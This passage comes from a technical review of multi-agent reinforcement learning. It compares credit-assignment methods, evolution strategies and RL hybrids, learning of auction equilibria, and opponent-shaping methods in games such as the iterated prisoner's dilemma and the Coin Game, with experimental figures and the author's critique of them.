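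The comparison would take a lot of computation if the critic needed an output for every joint action, since ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions. COMA's critic instead takes the teammates' actions as inputs and has only ten outputs, one for each action of the agent it is evaluating. The agents need the critic only during training, so afterwards each can act on its own observations.

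COMA can still be noisy if one agent's choice matters a lot. Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline with the lowest variance and added a practical approximation of it to multi-agent PPO. This reduced the standard deviation of the gradient's length by two thirds on one StarCraft map, but by only 9 per cent on a six-agent version of HalfCheetah.

MAPPO, the usual multi-agent version of PPO, is simpler. Its value function takes the state of the whole game as input, but not the agents' current actions. In the button game, it would predict 50.5 every time and remove none of the noise from teammates' actions. In a longer game, its prediction can fall after a teammate's mistake puts the team in a bad position, so that an agent acting later isn't penalised for that mistake. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that PPO with little tuning matched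 methods that reuse stored play on particle-world tasks, StarCraft, football and the card game Hanabi.

### Dividing up the team's value

Value decomposition extends Q-learning to teams. Each agent has a network that estimates the value of its own actions, and training fits a combination of these estimates to the team's reward. The simplest version, VDN, adds them up. After enough button games, every agent's network estimates that pressing is worth one point more than not pressing, because the sum can't fit all the results otherwise.

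*QMIX* (2018) replaces the sum with a small neural network whose output never falls when one agent's estimate rises. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) explains that the network can combine the estimates differently depending on the state of the game, as long as this condition holds. When each agent then chooses the action with its own highest estimate, the team's joint action also has the highest estimated value.

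The condition also limits what QMIX can represent. Suppose two agents have to lift a table. They earn 1 if both lift, −1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Lifting is the better choice only if the partner also lifts, so no fixed ranking of an agent's two actions is always right.

### How much the extra information helps

StarCraft battles are the standard test for teams that share one reward. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark in which a separate agent controls each unit and sees only what is nearby. The units fight as a team against the game's built-in program.

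Independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent's value function sees only that agent's observations, does surprisingly well. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020) reports median win rates of 80 per cent on a map called Corridor and 60 per cent on one where six units face eight. It quotes MAPPO win rates of 0 and about 9 per cent for comparison, but these come from another group's experiments, so differences in tuning may explain much of the gap.

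*SMACv2* (2022), which introduced a harder version of the benchmark, found almost no difference between MAPPO and IPPO. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, although it needed more computing power. According to *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the rewards in these battles come close to meeting QMIX's condition, so the battles suit it. A central critic can make a large difference in other tasks. In *CoRe-MARL* (2026), where agents learn to redistribute resources among service centres, MAPPO finished with an average return of −5.68 and IPPO with −17.81.

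Better credit assignment still seems to help on StarCraft. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that estimates the contributions of individuals and groups. The method significantly outperformed MAPPO and IPPO on SMACv2. The frequency of rewards also matters. With the usual frequent rewards, IPPO won every battle on an easy map with three units a side, but it never won there with sparse rewards in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025).

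### What evolution can do instead

Cooperative coevolution gives each agent its own population. To score an individual, the method puts it in a team with members of the other populations, often the best ones. Holding the teammates fixed removes the noise that changes in their weights would add to the score, but the method then has to test each agent separately.

For ES, changing one agent's weights at a time does not make the gradient estimate more accurate if the score is roughly linear near the current weights. Suppose there are ten agents with 1,000 weights each and a budget of 1,000 mirrored pairs. By Kaya and Hashemi's formula, changing all 10,000 weights at once gives an estimate whose variance is about ten times the squared length of the gradient. Changing one agent at a time leaves 100 pairs for each, and the variance is again about ten times the squared length. If the game also involves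 luck, changing one agent at a time is worse, because each agent's estimate averages over a tenth as many episodes.

Difference rewards are more promising. An agent's difference reward is the team's reward minus what the team would have received if that agent had taken some default action instead. COMA computes this difference with a learned critic, according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). ES could multiply each agent's noise by that agent's difference reward, which would reduce the variance in the example about tenfold.

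Calculating a difference reward requires knowing what would have happened without the agent. With ten agents, replaying the episode once for each agent takes eleven episodes instead of one, which cancels the gain. Difference rewards therefore help ES mainly when a program can calculate them from a record of the game. They can also be zero when an agent is doing the right thing. If a task needs three robots in the same place and only two have arrived, removing either one doesn't change the team's reward.

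### EGGROLL on three small team games

Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with ordinary ES and IPPO on three cooperative games in which agents move around a flat world. In Simple Spread, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. In Simple Speaker Listener, one agent knows which landmark is the target and must guide another agent there. In Simple Reference, two agents each know the other's target, and both can move and send messages.

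All three methods used networks with three layers of 64 units. Sarkar and colleagues ran an automated search for good settings for each method and game. In each game, the search chose the same batch size for all three methods: 128 for Simple Spread, 512 for Simple Speaker Listener and 4,096 for Simple Reference. EGGROLL used rank-1 noise throughout. As mentioned earlier, it was up to 2.4 times faster than ordinary ES on these games when batches were large. Sarkar and colleagues describe EGGROLL's scores as competitive, but do not claim that either version of ES beats IPPO.

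In the first two games, the search selected a noise scale of σ = 0.5 for both versions of ES. A network of this size has about 5,000 to 10,000 weights (d), so 1/√d is about 0.01. This σ is therefore far above the scale at which ES approaches the ordinary gradient according to Sarkar and colleagues' theorem. Because 0.5 was also the largest value tried, a larger σ might have worked better.

These games show that low-rank noise can train agents that have to coordinate and communicate. They are a weak test of credit assignment, because one or two teammates add little noise to the shared reward. The comparison with IPPO also leaves out QMIX and COMA, which were designed for larger teams. Other obstacles may matter more than credit assignment. *LERO* (2025) used a language model to write and evolve extra rewards and observations for agents trained by RL. On Simple Spread, MAPPO scored 24 per cent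 without this help, 32 per cent with evolved rewards and 74.7 per cent with evolved observations. Adding the evolved rewards to the evolved observations did not improve the score further. The agents' limited observations, rather than how training divided up the credit, apparently held MAPPO back there.

### Evolution for the team, gradients for the individual

Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination*, avoided dividing up the team's reward at all. Their method, MERL, is for games that also give each agent a frequent reward for some basic skill, such as getting close to a target. It works as follows:

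1. A population of ten teams plays the game. Each team is one network with shared lower layers and a separate output for each agent.
2. A genetic algorithm selects and mutates teams according to the team reward alone.
3. An RL learner trains another team on the individual rewards, using the experience of all the teams as well as its own.
4. From time to time, a copy of the learner's team replaces the weakest team in the population.

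The learner's copies survive selection if its skills help the team and die out otherwise, so nobody has to decide how many points of individual reward a point of team reward is worth.

Khadka and colleagues compared MERL with its evolutionary part alone and with two RL methods, MADDPG and MATD3, whose critics see all the agents. They ran each method five times and counted every step that any team in the population played.

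| Task | Individual reward | Team reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | Closeness to a faster prey | Number of catches | MERL best; evolution alone much slower |
| Physical deception | A team member's closeness to the target, less the adversary's | Total over the episode | Evolution alone equalled MERL, but learned more slowly |
| Keep-away | Closeness to the target | Sum of the individual rewards | Evolution alone slightly better than MERL |
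| Rovers | Closeness to the nearest site | Share of sites observed | MERL clearly best |

The rover task shows most clearly why two kinds of reward help. A site counts as observed only if enough rovers are there at the same time, and Khadka and colleagues tested requirements of one, three and seven rovers. If each rover had a 10 per cent chance of wandering to a given site, three would meet there once in 1,000 attempts and seven once in ten million. With evolution alone, teams therefore rarely receive a reward. An RL agent soon learns to drive to a site, but it gets no individual reward for waiting for the others.

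The other methods did much worse once a site needed more than three rovers, while MERL still learned when a site needed seven. In an example where each site needed three rovers, the MERL team split into two groups of three and observed three of the four sites. A team trained with MADDPG on a mixture of the two rewards observed none. Khadka and colleagues tried several weightings of this mixture with MATD3, but it made no progress with any of them.

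Keep-away is an exception, but it is consistent with this explanation. Its team reward is just the sum of the individual rewards, so separating them has no obvious benefit. Selection discarded almost all the copies that came from the RL learner, so MERL still had to train a learner that contributed almost nothing.

In the first three tasks, each method trained against its own opponent, which was also learning, so a team could score well partly because its opponent had learned badly. The rover task had no opponent, so that result is stronger evidence for MERL. Even there, MERL needs someone to supply a useful individual reward.

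### Hybrids on larger team games

Later hybrids have been tested on StarCraft. RACE (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2023) trains one team by RL alongside a population of evolved teams. All the teams share the layers that interpret observations, and evolution changes only a final linear layer for each agent. Evolution can also swap individual agents between teams, so a good agent can survive when its team is discarded. According to the survey *Bridging Evolutionary Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), RACE outperformed MERL and two RL methods, MATD3 and FACMAC, on StarCraft and multi-agent robot tasks, although it learned only from the team reward.

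*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) makes the comparison with MAPPO in a different game, simulated air combat. Its hybrid of evolution and MAPPO beat MAPPO, IPPO and an earlier evolutionary hybrid. Both results are evidence for adding evolution to RL. Nobody seems to have published a test of plain ES against MAPPO or QMIX on the StarCraft tasks, where ES would have to train larger teams without a critic to separate each agent's contribution.

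## Auctions and other games where payoffs jump

A sealed-bid auction takes only one move, so it has none of the long chains of actions that make credit assignment hard in Pong or StarCraft. It is still hard for gradient methods because its payoffs jump. In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one bid, and the highest bidder wins the item and pays that bid. If a bidder values the item at 0.8 and bids just below the rival, a tiny increase wins the item, and the payoff jumps from 0 to 0.8 minus the new bid. Price competition between two shops has the same kind of jump if the cheaper shop gets every customer.

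### A gradient that points the wrong way

Suppose the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5. A bid of b in this range wins with probability 2b and then earns 0.8 − b, so the expected payoff is

2b(0.8 − b)

This is a smooth curve that peaks at b = 0.4, where the bidder earns 0.32 on average. The slope is 1.6 − 4b, which is +0.8 at b = 0.2, so the bidder should bid more there.

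The rules of an auction, unlike those of Pong, are easy to write as a formula, so a program can differentiate the payoff of each auction it plays and average the results. But this average is a misleading guide to how the bid should change. If the bidder loses, a small change in the bid leaves the payoff at 0, so the slope is 0. If the bidder wins, each extra penny bid reduces the payoff by a penny, so the slope is −1. A bid of 0.2 wins 40 per cent of the time, so the average slope is −0.4. The program therefore lowers the bid, as it would for any bid that sometimes wins.

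This calculation leaves out the auctions that a higher bid would have won. Raising the bid from 0.20 to 0.21 wins two more auctions in every hundred, each worth 0.59, which adds 0.0118 to the average payoff. Paying 0.01 more in the other 40 wins lowers it by only 0.004. The whole benefit comes from the jump in payoff when a loss becomes a win, which the derivative on either side of the jump does not include.

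In *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions*, Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues (2021) trained bidders in single-item auctions with a form of policy gradient that differentiates the payoff with respect to the bid. All the bidders ended up bidding 0, whatever the item was worth to them.

### How ES picks up the jump

ES compares payoffs instead of differentiating them. Take the simplest possible policy, whose only weight is the bid itself, and a mirrored pair of copies that bid 0.25 and 0.15 against the same rival bids:

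- The rival bids below 0.15 in 30 per cent of auctions. Both copies win, and the higher bid earns 0.10 less.
- The rival bids between 0.15 and 0.25 in 20 per cent. Only the higher bid wins, and it earns 0.55.
- In the other 50 per cent, both copies lose.

The higher bid earns 0.08 more on average. Dividing by the difference of 0.10 between the bids gives 0.8, the true slope.

The blurring described earlier helps here even though the expected payoff is already smooth, because a program can play only a finite batch of auctions. Its average payoff over the batch, plotted against its bid, is a sawtooth that jumps up at each rival bid and falls in between. Copies whose bids are spread across many of these teeth reveal the overall trend.

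### Neural pseudogradient ascent

So far the rival has been fixed and the bidder has had only one value. A bidder whose value can vary needs a bid function, which gives a bid for each possible value. Each bidder knows its own value but only the probability distribution of the others' values. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a set of bid functions, one for each bidder, in which no bidder can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own function. If two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both to bid half their value. The rival's bids are then spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, as in the example, so the best bid for a value of 0.8 is 0.4.

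Economists know such formulas for very few auctions with several items. Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games using Artificial Neural Networks*, presented neural pseudogradient ascent (NPGA), which uses ES to search for the bid functions. Each bidder has a small neural network that takes its value as input and outputs a bid. The researchers first trained the networks to bid their full value, because a network that starts out never winning has nothing to learn from. NPGA then repeats these steps:

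1. Draw values for all the bidders in a large batch of auctions, typically 131,072.
2. Play the batch with the current networks and record each bidder's average payoff as a baseline.
3. For each bidder, make 64 noisy copies of its network. Each copy plays the same batch against the other bidders' current networks, and its fitness is its average payoff minus the baseline.
4. Update the bidder's weights with the usual ES formula.

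All bidders move at the same time. In a symmetric auction, where their values come from the same distribution, they can share one network.

The main weaknesses of ES don't arise in these games. A network with one input, two layers of ten units and one output has only 141 weights, so 64 copies are enough for a usable estimate. All the copies play the same batch, so most of the luck cancels when NPGA compares them. The auctions are so simple that a GPU can play the 8.4 million needed for one bidder's update in well under a second.

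### How close the learned bids come

Heidekrüger and colleagues tested NPGA on 21 auction settings, 18 of which have a known equilibrium. The table shows four of the single-item auctions. The distance is the typical (root mean square) gap between the learned bid and the equilibrium bid. The loss is the payoff a bidder loses by using the learned bids instead of the equilibrium bids against equilibrium opponents.

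| Values | Bidders | Distance | Loss | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread, 0 to 10 | 2 | 0.0072 | 0.0000 | 0.31 |
| Evenly spread, 0 to 10 | 10 | 0.0303 | 0.0001 | 0.73 |
| Normal, mean 15, s.d. 10 | 2 | 0.3684 | 0.0079 | 0.31 |
| Normal, mean 15, s.d. 10 | 10 | 1.8801 | 0.0169 | 0.68 |

The runs with evenly spread values took 5,000 updates, which lasted between about 26 minutes and an hour. Those with normally distributed values took 20,000 updates, which lasted almost four hours with ten bidders. The large distance in the last row matters less than it seems to, because a bidder with a low value hardly ever beats nine others, so a bad bid barely lowers its average payoff. For the same reason, ES gets little information about how to improve that bid.

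Auctions of several items are a harder test. In one standard model, two local bidders each want one of two items and a global bidder wants both, much as regional telephone companies compete with a national one for radio spectrum. The local bidders win only if their bids together exceed the global bid, so each is tempted to let the other pay. The local bidders' values lay between 0 and 1, and NPGA's bids for them were within 0.004 to 0.008 of the known equilibria.

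The largest auction tested had six bidders, six items and no known equilibrium, so Heidekrüger and colleagues estimated how much a bidder could gain by changing its bids. The estimate was less than 1 per cent of the bidder's payoff. With first-price payments, NPGA took 81 minutes on one GPU. An earlier method by Bosshard and others took 54,384 CPU core-hours, but its solution was more precise. Whatever the items were worth to a bidder, it could gain at most an estimated 0.0037 by changing its bids, compared with 0.0109 for NPGA. Under a payment rule that requires solving an optimisation problem for every auction, each NPGA update took 275 seconds, and 1,000 updates took about three days.

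Bichler and colleagues say that a first-price auction of four identical items to four bidders also converged to an estimated loss below 1 per cent, but their supplementary results give 7.2 per cent. In another four-item auction, where the best policy is to bid one's true value for every item, the networks did not learn to bid for a fourth item. No bidder won all four items during training, so their bids for the fourth never affected a score.

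NPGA also produced results that economists had not derived. When two bidders competed for two items and their values were very strongly correlated, the networks learned to bid a small amount for one item and nothing for the other. The bidders shared the items cheaply, and the seller's revenue collapsed.

### Why the bids settle down

Simultaneous gradient steps circled the equilibrium in matching pennies, so their success here is surprising. Bichler and colleagues offer a proof for symmetric auctions, but it covers a restricted game where all bidders must always use the same bid function. An equilibrium of that game may not be an equilibrium of the auction itself. For example, if two bidders with values between 0 and 1 both bid a fraction c of their value, each earns (1 − c)/3 on average. Their earnings are highest when both bid almost nothing, but either could then gain by bidding more.

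NPGA does not end up there because it tests changes to one bidder's network while the rival's stays fixed. Each bidder gains by bidding slightly more when both bid less than half their value, and by bidding slightly less when both bid more than half. Small steps therefore lead both to bid half their value, at least among bid functions of this simple form. Heidekrüger and colleagues prove convergence more generally under a condition on the payoffs, but they could check that condition only numerically in their auctions. The proof also assumes a special kind of network that they did not use.

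*Learning Equilibria in Asymmetric Auction Games* (2023) extends NPGA to bidders with different value distributions, who need separate networks. If noisy copies of each network are tested separately, the number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of bidders. In *Joint-perturbation simultaneous pseudo-gradient*, Martin and Sandholm (2024) instead add noise to all the networks at once and multiply each player's noise by that player's payoff, so each evaluation can be used to update every network. They report that this significantly shortened the time needed to reach an approximate equilibrium in several games.

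### Randomised bids solve the same problem

RL can also handle the jump if the policy chooses its bids at random. Suppose the bidder with value 0.8 draws its bid from a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.05. REINFORCE multiplies the payoff by (bid − mean)/0.05², so it never differentiates the payoff. A bid of 0.25 wins half the time and contributes 0.55 × 20 = 11 when it wins. A bid of 0.15 wins 30 per cent of the time and contributes 0.65 × (−20) = −13 when it wins. The average contribution of the two bids is (5.5 − 3.9)/2 = 0.8, which is again the true slope. With one weight and one decision, this is the same calculation as ES.

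*Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler, 2023) applies REINFORCE and PPO to games with several rounds. In one game, a seller auctions identical items one after another, and each bidder wants only one item. With two items, three bidders and first-price payments, the equilibrium is to bid a third of one's value in the first round and half in the second. For values between 0 and 1, PPO's typical distance from equilibrium rose from 0.0047 with one item to 0.0056 with four, while REINFORCE's rose from 0.0060 to 0.0110.

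The NPGA tests also include one of these settings, a single item and two bidders with evenly spread values. On the same 0-to-1 scale, NPGA's distance was about 0.0007, between a sixth and an eighth of the RL methods' distances. The studies' training setups differed, and the gap in distance has almost no effect on payoffs. In the example with value 0.8, missing the best bid by 0.005 lowers the payoff of 0.32 by 0.00005.

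Pieroth and colleagues also trained agents on a contest with four players in two pairs. In the first round, everyone pays their bid and the higher bidder in each pair advances. In the final, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total bid. Both RL methods came close to the known equilibrium, and PPO came closer. The researchers also studied price competition in which one firm moves first. In a two-round auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, three bidders with separate networks consistently settled on an equilibrium in which one bid less than the other two in the first round. Pieroth and colleagues had not found this equilibrium in the literature.

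Checking such results can take a lot of computation. Their program searches for a better reply on a grid of values and bids. The search took about two minutes for a two-stage game and five hours for a four-stage one.

Randomised bids have a drawback if the equilibrium is a single bid for each value. The policy has to become less random to reach it, which makes the policy gradient noisier, as described earlier. In *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat (2024) trained PPO on eleven kinds of auction and lists the collapse of policies as their randomness shrinks among the problems still to be solved. The noisier gradient is a likely cause of this collapse.

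### When the best bid function is a mixture

NPGA looks for a single bid function per bidder, but some games have no equilibrium of that kind. In *Evolution Strategies for Approximate Solution of Bayesian Games*, Li and Wellman (2021) used ES to look for both single bid functions and mixtures of them. They studied symmetric Bayesian games with a single move, where players have private information, as bidders do in auctions.

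Their minimax method runs one ES inside another. The inner ES looks for the best reply to the current bid function, and the regret is the gain from switching to that reply. The outer ES changes the bid function to reduce the regret, which is zero at an equilibrium. The method recovered the known solutions of first-, second- and third-price auctions, but failed on all-pay auctions, where losers also pay.

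For mixtures, they kept a collection of bid functions, repeatedly using ES to find a best reply to some combination of them and adding that reply to the collection. They compared three combinations: the latest member only, all members equally, and an equilibrium among the members. The table gives the final regret in two games with five bidders and five goods. In one, the goods are time slots and bidders need a certain number of them to finish a job, while in the other, the goods are identical and each extra one is worth less.

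| Method | Time slots | Identical goods |
|---|---|---|
| Latest member only | 19.1 | 49.7 |
| All members equally | 3.47 | 28.9 |
| Equilibrium among members | 2.51 | 26.0 |
| Minimax | 3.51 | 7.62 |
| Hand-designed strategy | 5.30 | 11.0 |

Replying only to the latest member led to cycles here, as in rock-paper-scissors, and did poorly in nearly all the tests, which had up to 15 bidders. Mixtures did best for time slots, where a bidder who gets too few slots earns nothing from them, and a single bid function did best for identical goods. The regrets are probably too low, because Li and Wellman measured them only against bid functions their own methods had produced.

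### Putting the auction on a grid

Small auctions can be solved without ES or a neural network. Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner (2023), in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games*, divide the possible values and bids into steps. A strategy is then a table with the probability of each bid for each value. Their method, SODA, calculates the expected payoff of every bid and shifts probability towards the bids that have done best over all rounds so far. For a value of 0.8 in the first example, bids of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 have expected payoffs of 0.24, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.30, so probability moves to 0.4. The jump causes no trouble because SODA compares the payoffs of separate bids instead of following a slope.

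SODA solves symmetric auctions in seconds and is much faster than NPGA when there are few bidders and items. It is also easier to analyse, because a bidder's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities. If SODA settles on one bid for each value, the result must be an equilibrium of the auction on the grid. NPGA needs a separate, computationally intensive check to show that its result is an equilibrium. For single-item auctions, Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner also show that the equilibrium on the grid approximates an equilibrium of the original auction, if one exists. They cannot guarantee in advance that SODA will settle.

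The table grows quickly with the number of items. With 64 steps for the value and 64 for the bid, a table for one item has 4,096 entries. If a bidder has a separate value and a separate bid for each of two items, the table has 16.8 million entries, while NPGA's network needs only 21 more weights.

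## Influencing how an opponent learns

In the auction experiments, each bidder tested changes to its own bids against its rivals' current bids. But a rival that is still learning will respond to those changes, and an agent can take advantage of this if it plays many episodes against the same rival and is trained on its total reward across them. A move that loses a little in one episode can then be worthwhile if it changes what the rival learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

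### Why plain learners end up defecting

The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) uses a version where both players score −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the cooperator −3. Defecting therefore gains a player one point whatever the other does, although both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

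In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, players repeat the game and can react to earlier moves. One strategy, tit-for-tat, copies the opponent's last move. Against it, always cooperating earns −1 per round and always defecting earns close to −2, so a learner has a reason to cooperate. But two naive learners, which each follow their own gradient as if the other would never change, usually don't learn to cooperate. In Lu and colleagues' tests, they averaged −1.98 each, which is almost complete mutual defection.

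A shaper can do better than tit-for-tat by defecting some of the time. The opponent is still slightly better off cooperating than defecting, but most of the benefit goes to the shaper. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such extortion strategies in 2012.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) divides shaping methods into two families. The first builds the opponent's next update into the agent's own learning rule. The best-known example is LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), from 2018, which differentiates through that update. LOLA requires access to the opponent's weights and learning rule, and it accounts for only the next step or so of the opponent's learning. In the second family, the agent learns by trial and error how its play affects the opponent's learning.

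### Turning the series into a game

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), belongs to the second family. It treats the whole series as one larger game, the meta-game, in which each step is a complete episode of the original game. The state consists of both players' current policies. The shaper acts by choosing its policy for the next episode, and its reward is its return in that episode. The opponent then updates by its own rule, which the shaper doesn't need to know.

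Any method that maximises return can train the network that makes these choices. Lu and colleagues tried PPO and a genetic algorithm (GA) on series of 100 episodes. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, PPO did better against a naive learner (−0.51 per round, against −0.75 for the GA), but the GA did better against LOLA (−0.73 against −1.03). In matching pennies, PPO did better against all three kinds of opponent. Evolution had no general advantage here, but these meta-games were short. The program calculated each episode's expected return exactly, so a series had only 100 decisions and no randomness from individual moves.

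The naive learner averaged −2.14 against the PPO-trained shaper, a worse score than mutual defection gives. The shaper played tit-for-tat until the opponent was cooperating, then alternated between extortion and plain defection faster than the opponent could adjust.

### Shaper, step by step

In larger games, a shaper cannot simply output a new set of weights for every episode. M-FOS then uses two networks with memory. One reads the previous episode and outputs a short list of numbers, and the other takes this list as an extra input and plays the game. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, replaced the pair with a single network. Their method, Shaper, works as follows:

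1. Start a trial with a new opponent and clear the shaper's memory.
2. Play one episode. The opponent then updates its weights by PPO. The shaper's weights stay the same, but it keeps its memory.
3. Repeat step 2 until the trial ends, and add up the shaper's rewards.
4. Use this total as the fitness of one noisy copy of the shaper. When all the copies have finished their trials, update the shaper's weights by ES.

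The memory lets the shaper react to moves within an episode and to changes in the opponent's play between episodes.

In the longest games Khan and colleagues tried, a trial has 500 episodes of 128 steps, or 64,000 decisions. A move in the first episode may matter mainly because it affects what the opponent does hundreds of episodes later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward only ten episodes away would count for less than three millionths of its value. A value function is also hard to learn, because future rewards depend on the opponent's weights, which the shaper cannot observe.

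The variance argument favours ES in this kind of game. Vemula and colleagues' rule, which compares the number of weights with the number of decisions, also favours ES, since Shaper's network for these games has 21,896 weights. In Lu and colleagues' meta-game, the network had about 4,000 weights and chose five numbers at each of 100 steps, so the rule favours adding noise to the actions, as PPO does.

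### The same method trained by ES and by RL

Khan and colleagues trained M-FOS by both ES and PPO, which is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two families in a game with several learners. They used three games:

- In the Coin Game, two players of different colours pick up coins on a small grid. Any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2.
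- In the prisoner's dilemma "in the Matrix", players walk around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one hits the other with a beam, they play the dilemma, and the mix of coins each has collected sets its probability of cooperating.
- Matching pennies in the Matrix works in the same way.

The table gives the average reward per episode, first for the shaper and then for its naive opponent. The last row shows two naive learners trained together.

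| Method | Coin Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper (ES) | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 | 0.14, −0.14 |
| M-FOS (ES) | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 | 0.11, −0.11 |
| M-FOS (RL) | 0.94, −0.23 | 7.42, 7.28 | 0.04, −0.04 |
| Naive learners | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 | −0.10, 0.10 |

M-FOS did better with ES than with RL in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, ES doubled the shaper's reward and more than tripled the opponent's. The gap remained when Khan and colleagues made the trials longer.

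### Does only evolution work in long games?

Khan and colleagues conclude that only evolutionary meta-learning is effective in these long games. That is a strong claim to rest on one RL baseline. They never trained Shaper with RL, and the RL version of M-FOS did somewhat better than naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma.

It is also unclear how hard Khan and colleagues tried to make the RL version work. They searched for good settings by varying network sizes, population sizes and two properties of the opponent. Population size matters only for ES, and they list no PPO settings for the RL shaper. Training a shaper on the prisoner's dilemma took about five days on eight GPUs. Shaper's settings imply about 3.2 trillion decisions, roughly 13,000 times as many as ES used for each Atari game in 2017. The paper gives no separate figure for the RL version, so ES may have had far more play to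 learn from.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. For the prisoner's dilemma, the paper's appendix gives M-FOS median scores of 10.47 with ES and 7.39 with RL, a much smaller lead. Khan and colleagues report a mean of 15.49 and a standard deviation of 1.28 for the ES version. That mean and the median of 10.47 cannot describe the same scores, because a mean and median never differ by more than one standard deviation. The 100 seeds behind each average also seem to be 100 new opponents for a trained shaper rather than 100 training runs, so they give little evidence of what would happen if someone trained the shapers again.

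The design of the shaper mattered almost as much as the training method. In the prisoner's dilemma, switching M-FOS from RL to ES raised the mean score by about 8 points, and switching from M-FOS to Shaper while keeping ES added another 7. Khan and colleagues' ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, test the effect of memory but don't compare ES with RL. In matching pennies with episodes of only two rounds, Shaper scored 0.5 per round, but a version that lost its memory between episodes scored 0. With 100 rounds per episode, both scored 0.5, because one episode was long enough for the agent to work out how the opponent was playing.

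### A missing factor in the RL version

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found a fault in the policy gradient rule in M-FOS's public code. A naive learner usually plays a batch of games in parallel and learns from their average, so one move by the shaper influences the update only slightly, but that influence then spreads to every game in the batch.

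Suppose there are 16 parallel games. A generous move immediately loses the shaper 1 point, but its effect on the opponent's learning later gains the shaper 3 points in total across the 16 games. The move gains 2 points overall, so training should make it more likely. The M-FOS rule averages the later gain over the 16 games but counts the immediate loss in full. It therefore credits the move with 3/16 − 1, or about −0.81, and makes it less likely. The incentive to shape weakens as the number of parallel games grows.

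Meulemans and colleagues' method, COALA-PG, divides the immediate reward by 16 as well, which makes the gradient estimate correct on average. This mistake cannot occur in ES, which uses only the total reward. The RL version in Khan and colleagues' comparison may well have had the same fault, since three of M-FOS's four authors also worked on Shaper. If it did, part of ES's lead comes from a missing factor in the RL code.

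### Shaping with policy gradients

COALA-PG shaped naive learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, while the M-FOS rule mostly failed to with the same network. COALA-PG also worked in CleanUp-lite, where two players pick apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. A series lasted 100 episodes of 64 steps, or 6,400 decisions, and Meulemans and colleagues trained the shaper by PPO without discounting. The shaper's opponents learned to do more of the cleaning and to attack less often. Policy gradients can therefore shape an opponent over thousands of decisions. But Khan and colleagues' longest trials were ten times as long, and Meulemans and colleagues did not run ES for comparison.

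Other RL methods avoid the long series. Advantage Alignment changes only PPO's estimate of how good an action is. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), it adds a term that multiplies how well the agent's own past actions turned out by how much the current action helps the other players. The term favours actions that help the others if play has gone well for the agent, and actions that hurt them if it has gone badly. The method resembles tit-for-tat and works with more than two players.

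Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested many of these methods independently in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* and could not reproduce some of the RL results. All six of their attempts to reproduce Advantage Alignment's published result in the iterated prisoner's dilemma failed. Their reconstruction of COALA-PG shaped naive learners as reported, but did not reproduce the training in mixed groups described below.

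M-FOS did better than expected when Lee and colleagues ran it with its original settings, which use PPO for the Coin Game. Against a naive learner, it earned 0.41 points per step and Shaper earned 0.53. In Khan and colleagues' table, the RL version of M-FOS earned only a fifth as much as Shaper. Khan and colleagues' RL baseline may have been weak, but the length of the series could also explain the difference, because Lee and colleagues' series had only 16 episodes of 16 steps.

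Lee and colleagues also introduced DUOS, which learns a rule for updating the shaper's policy after each match. They trained the rule with a REINFORCE-style gradient, adding noise to the updates it produced. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a naive opponent ended up cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4 per cent. When Lee and colleagues replayed each series with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match, the opponent cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds, so the earlier cooperation depended on how DUOS's policy changed over the series. In the Coin Game, however, the learned rule was almost identical to plain REINFORCE and did not shape the opponent.

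### Exploitation and cooperation

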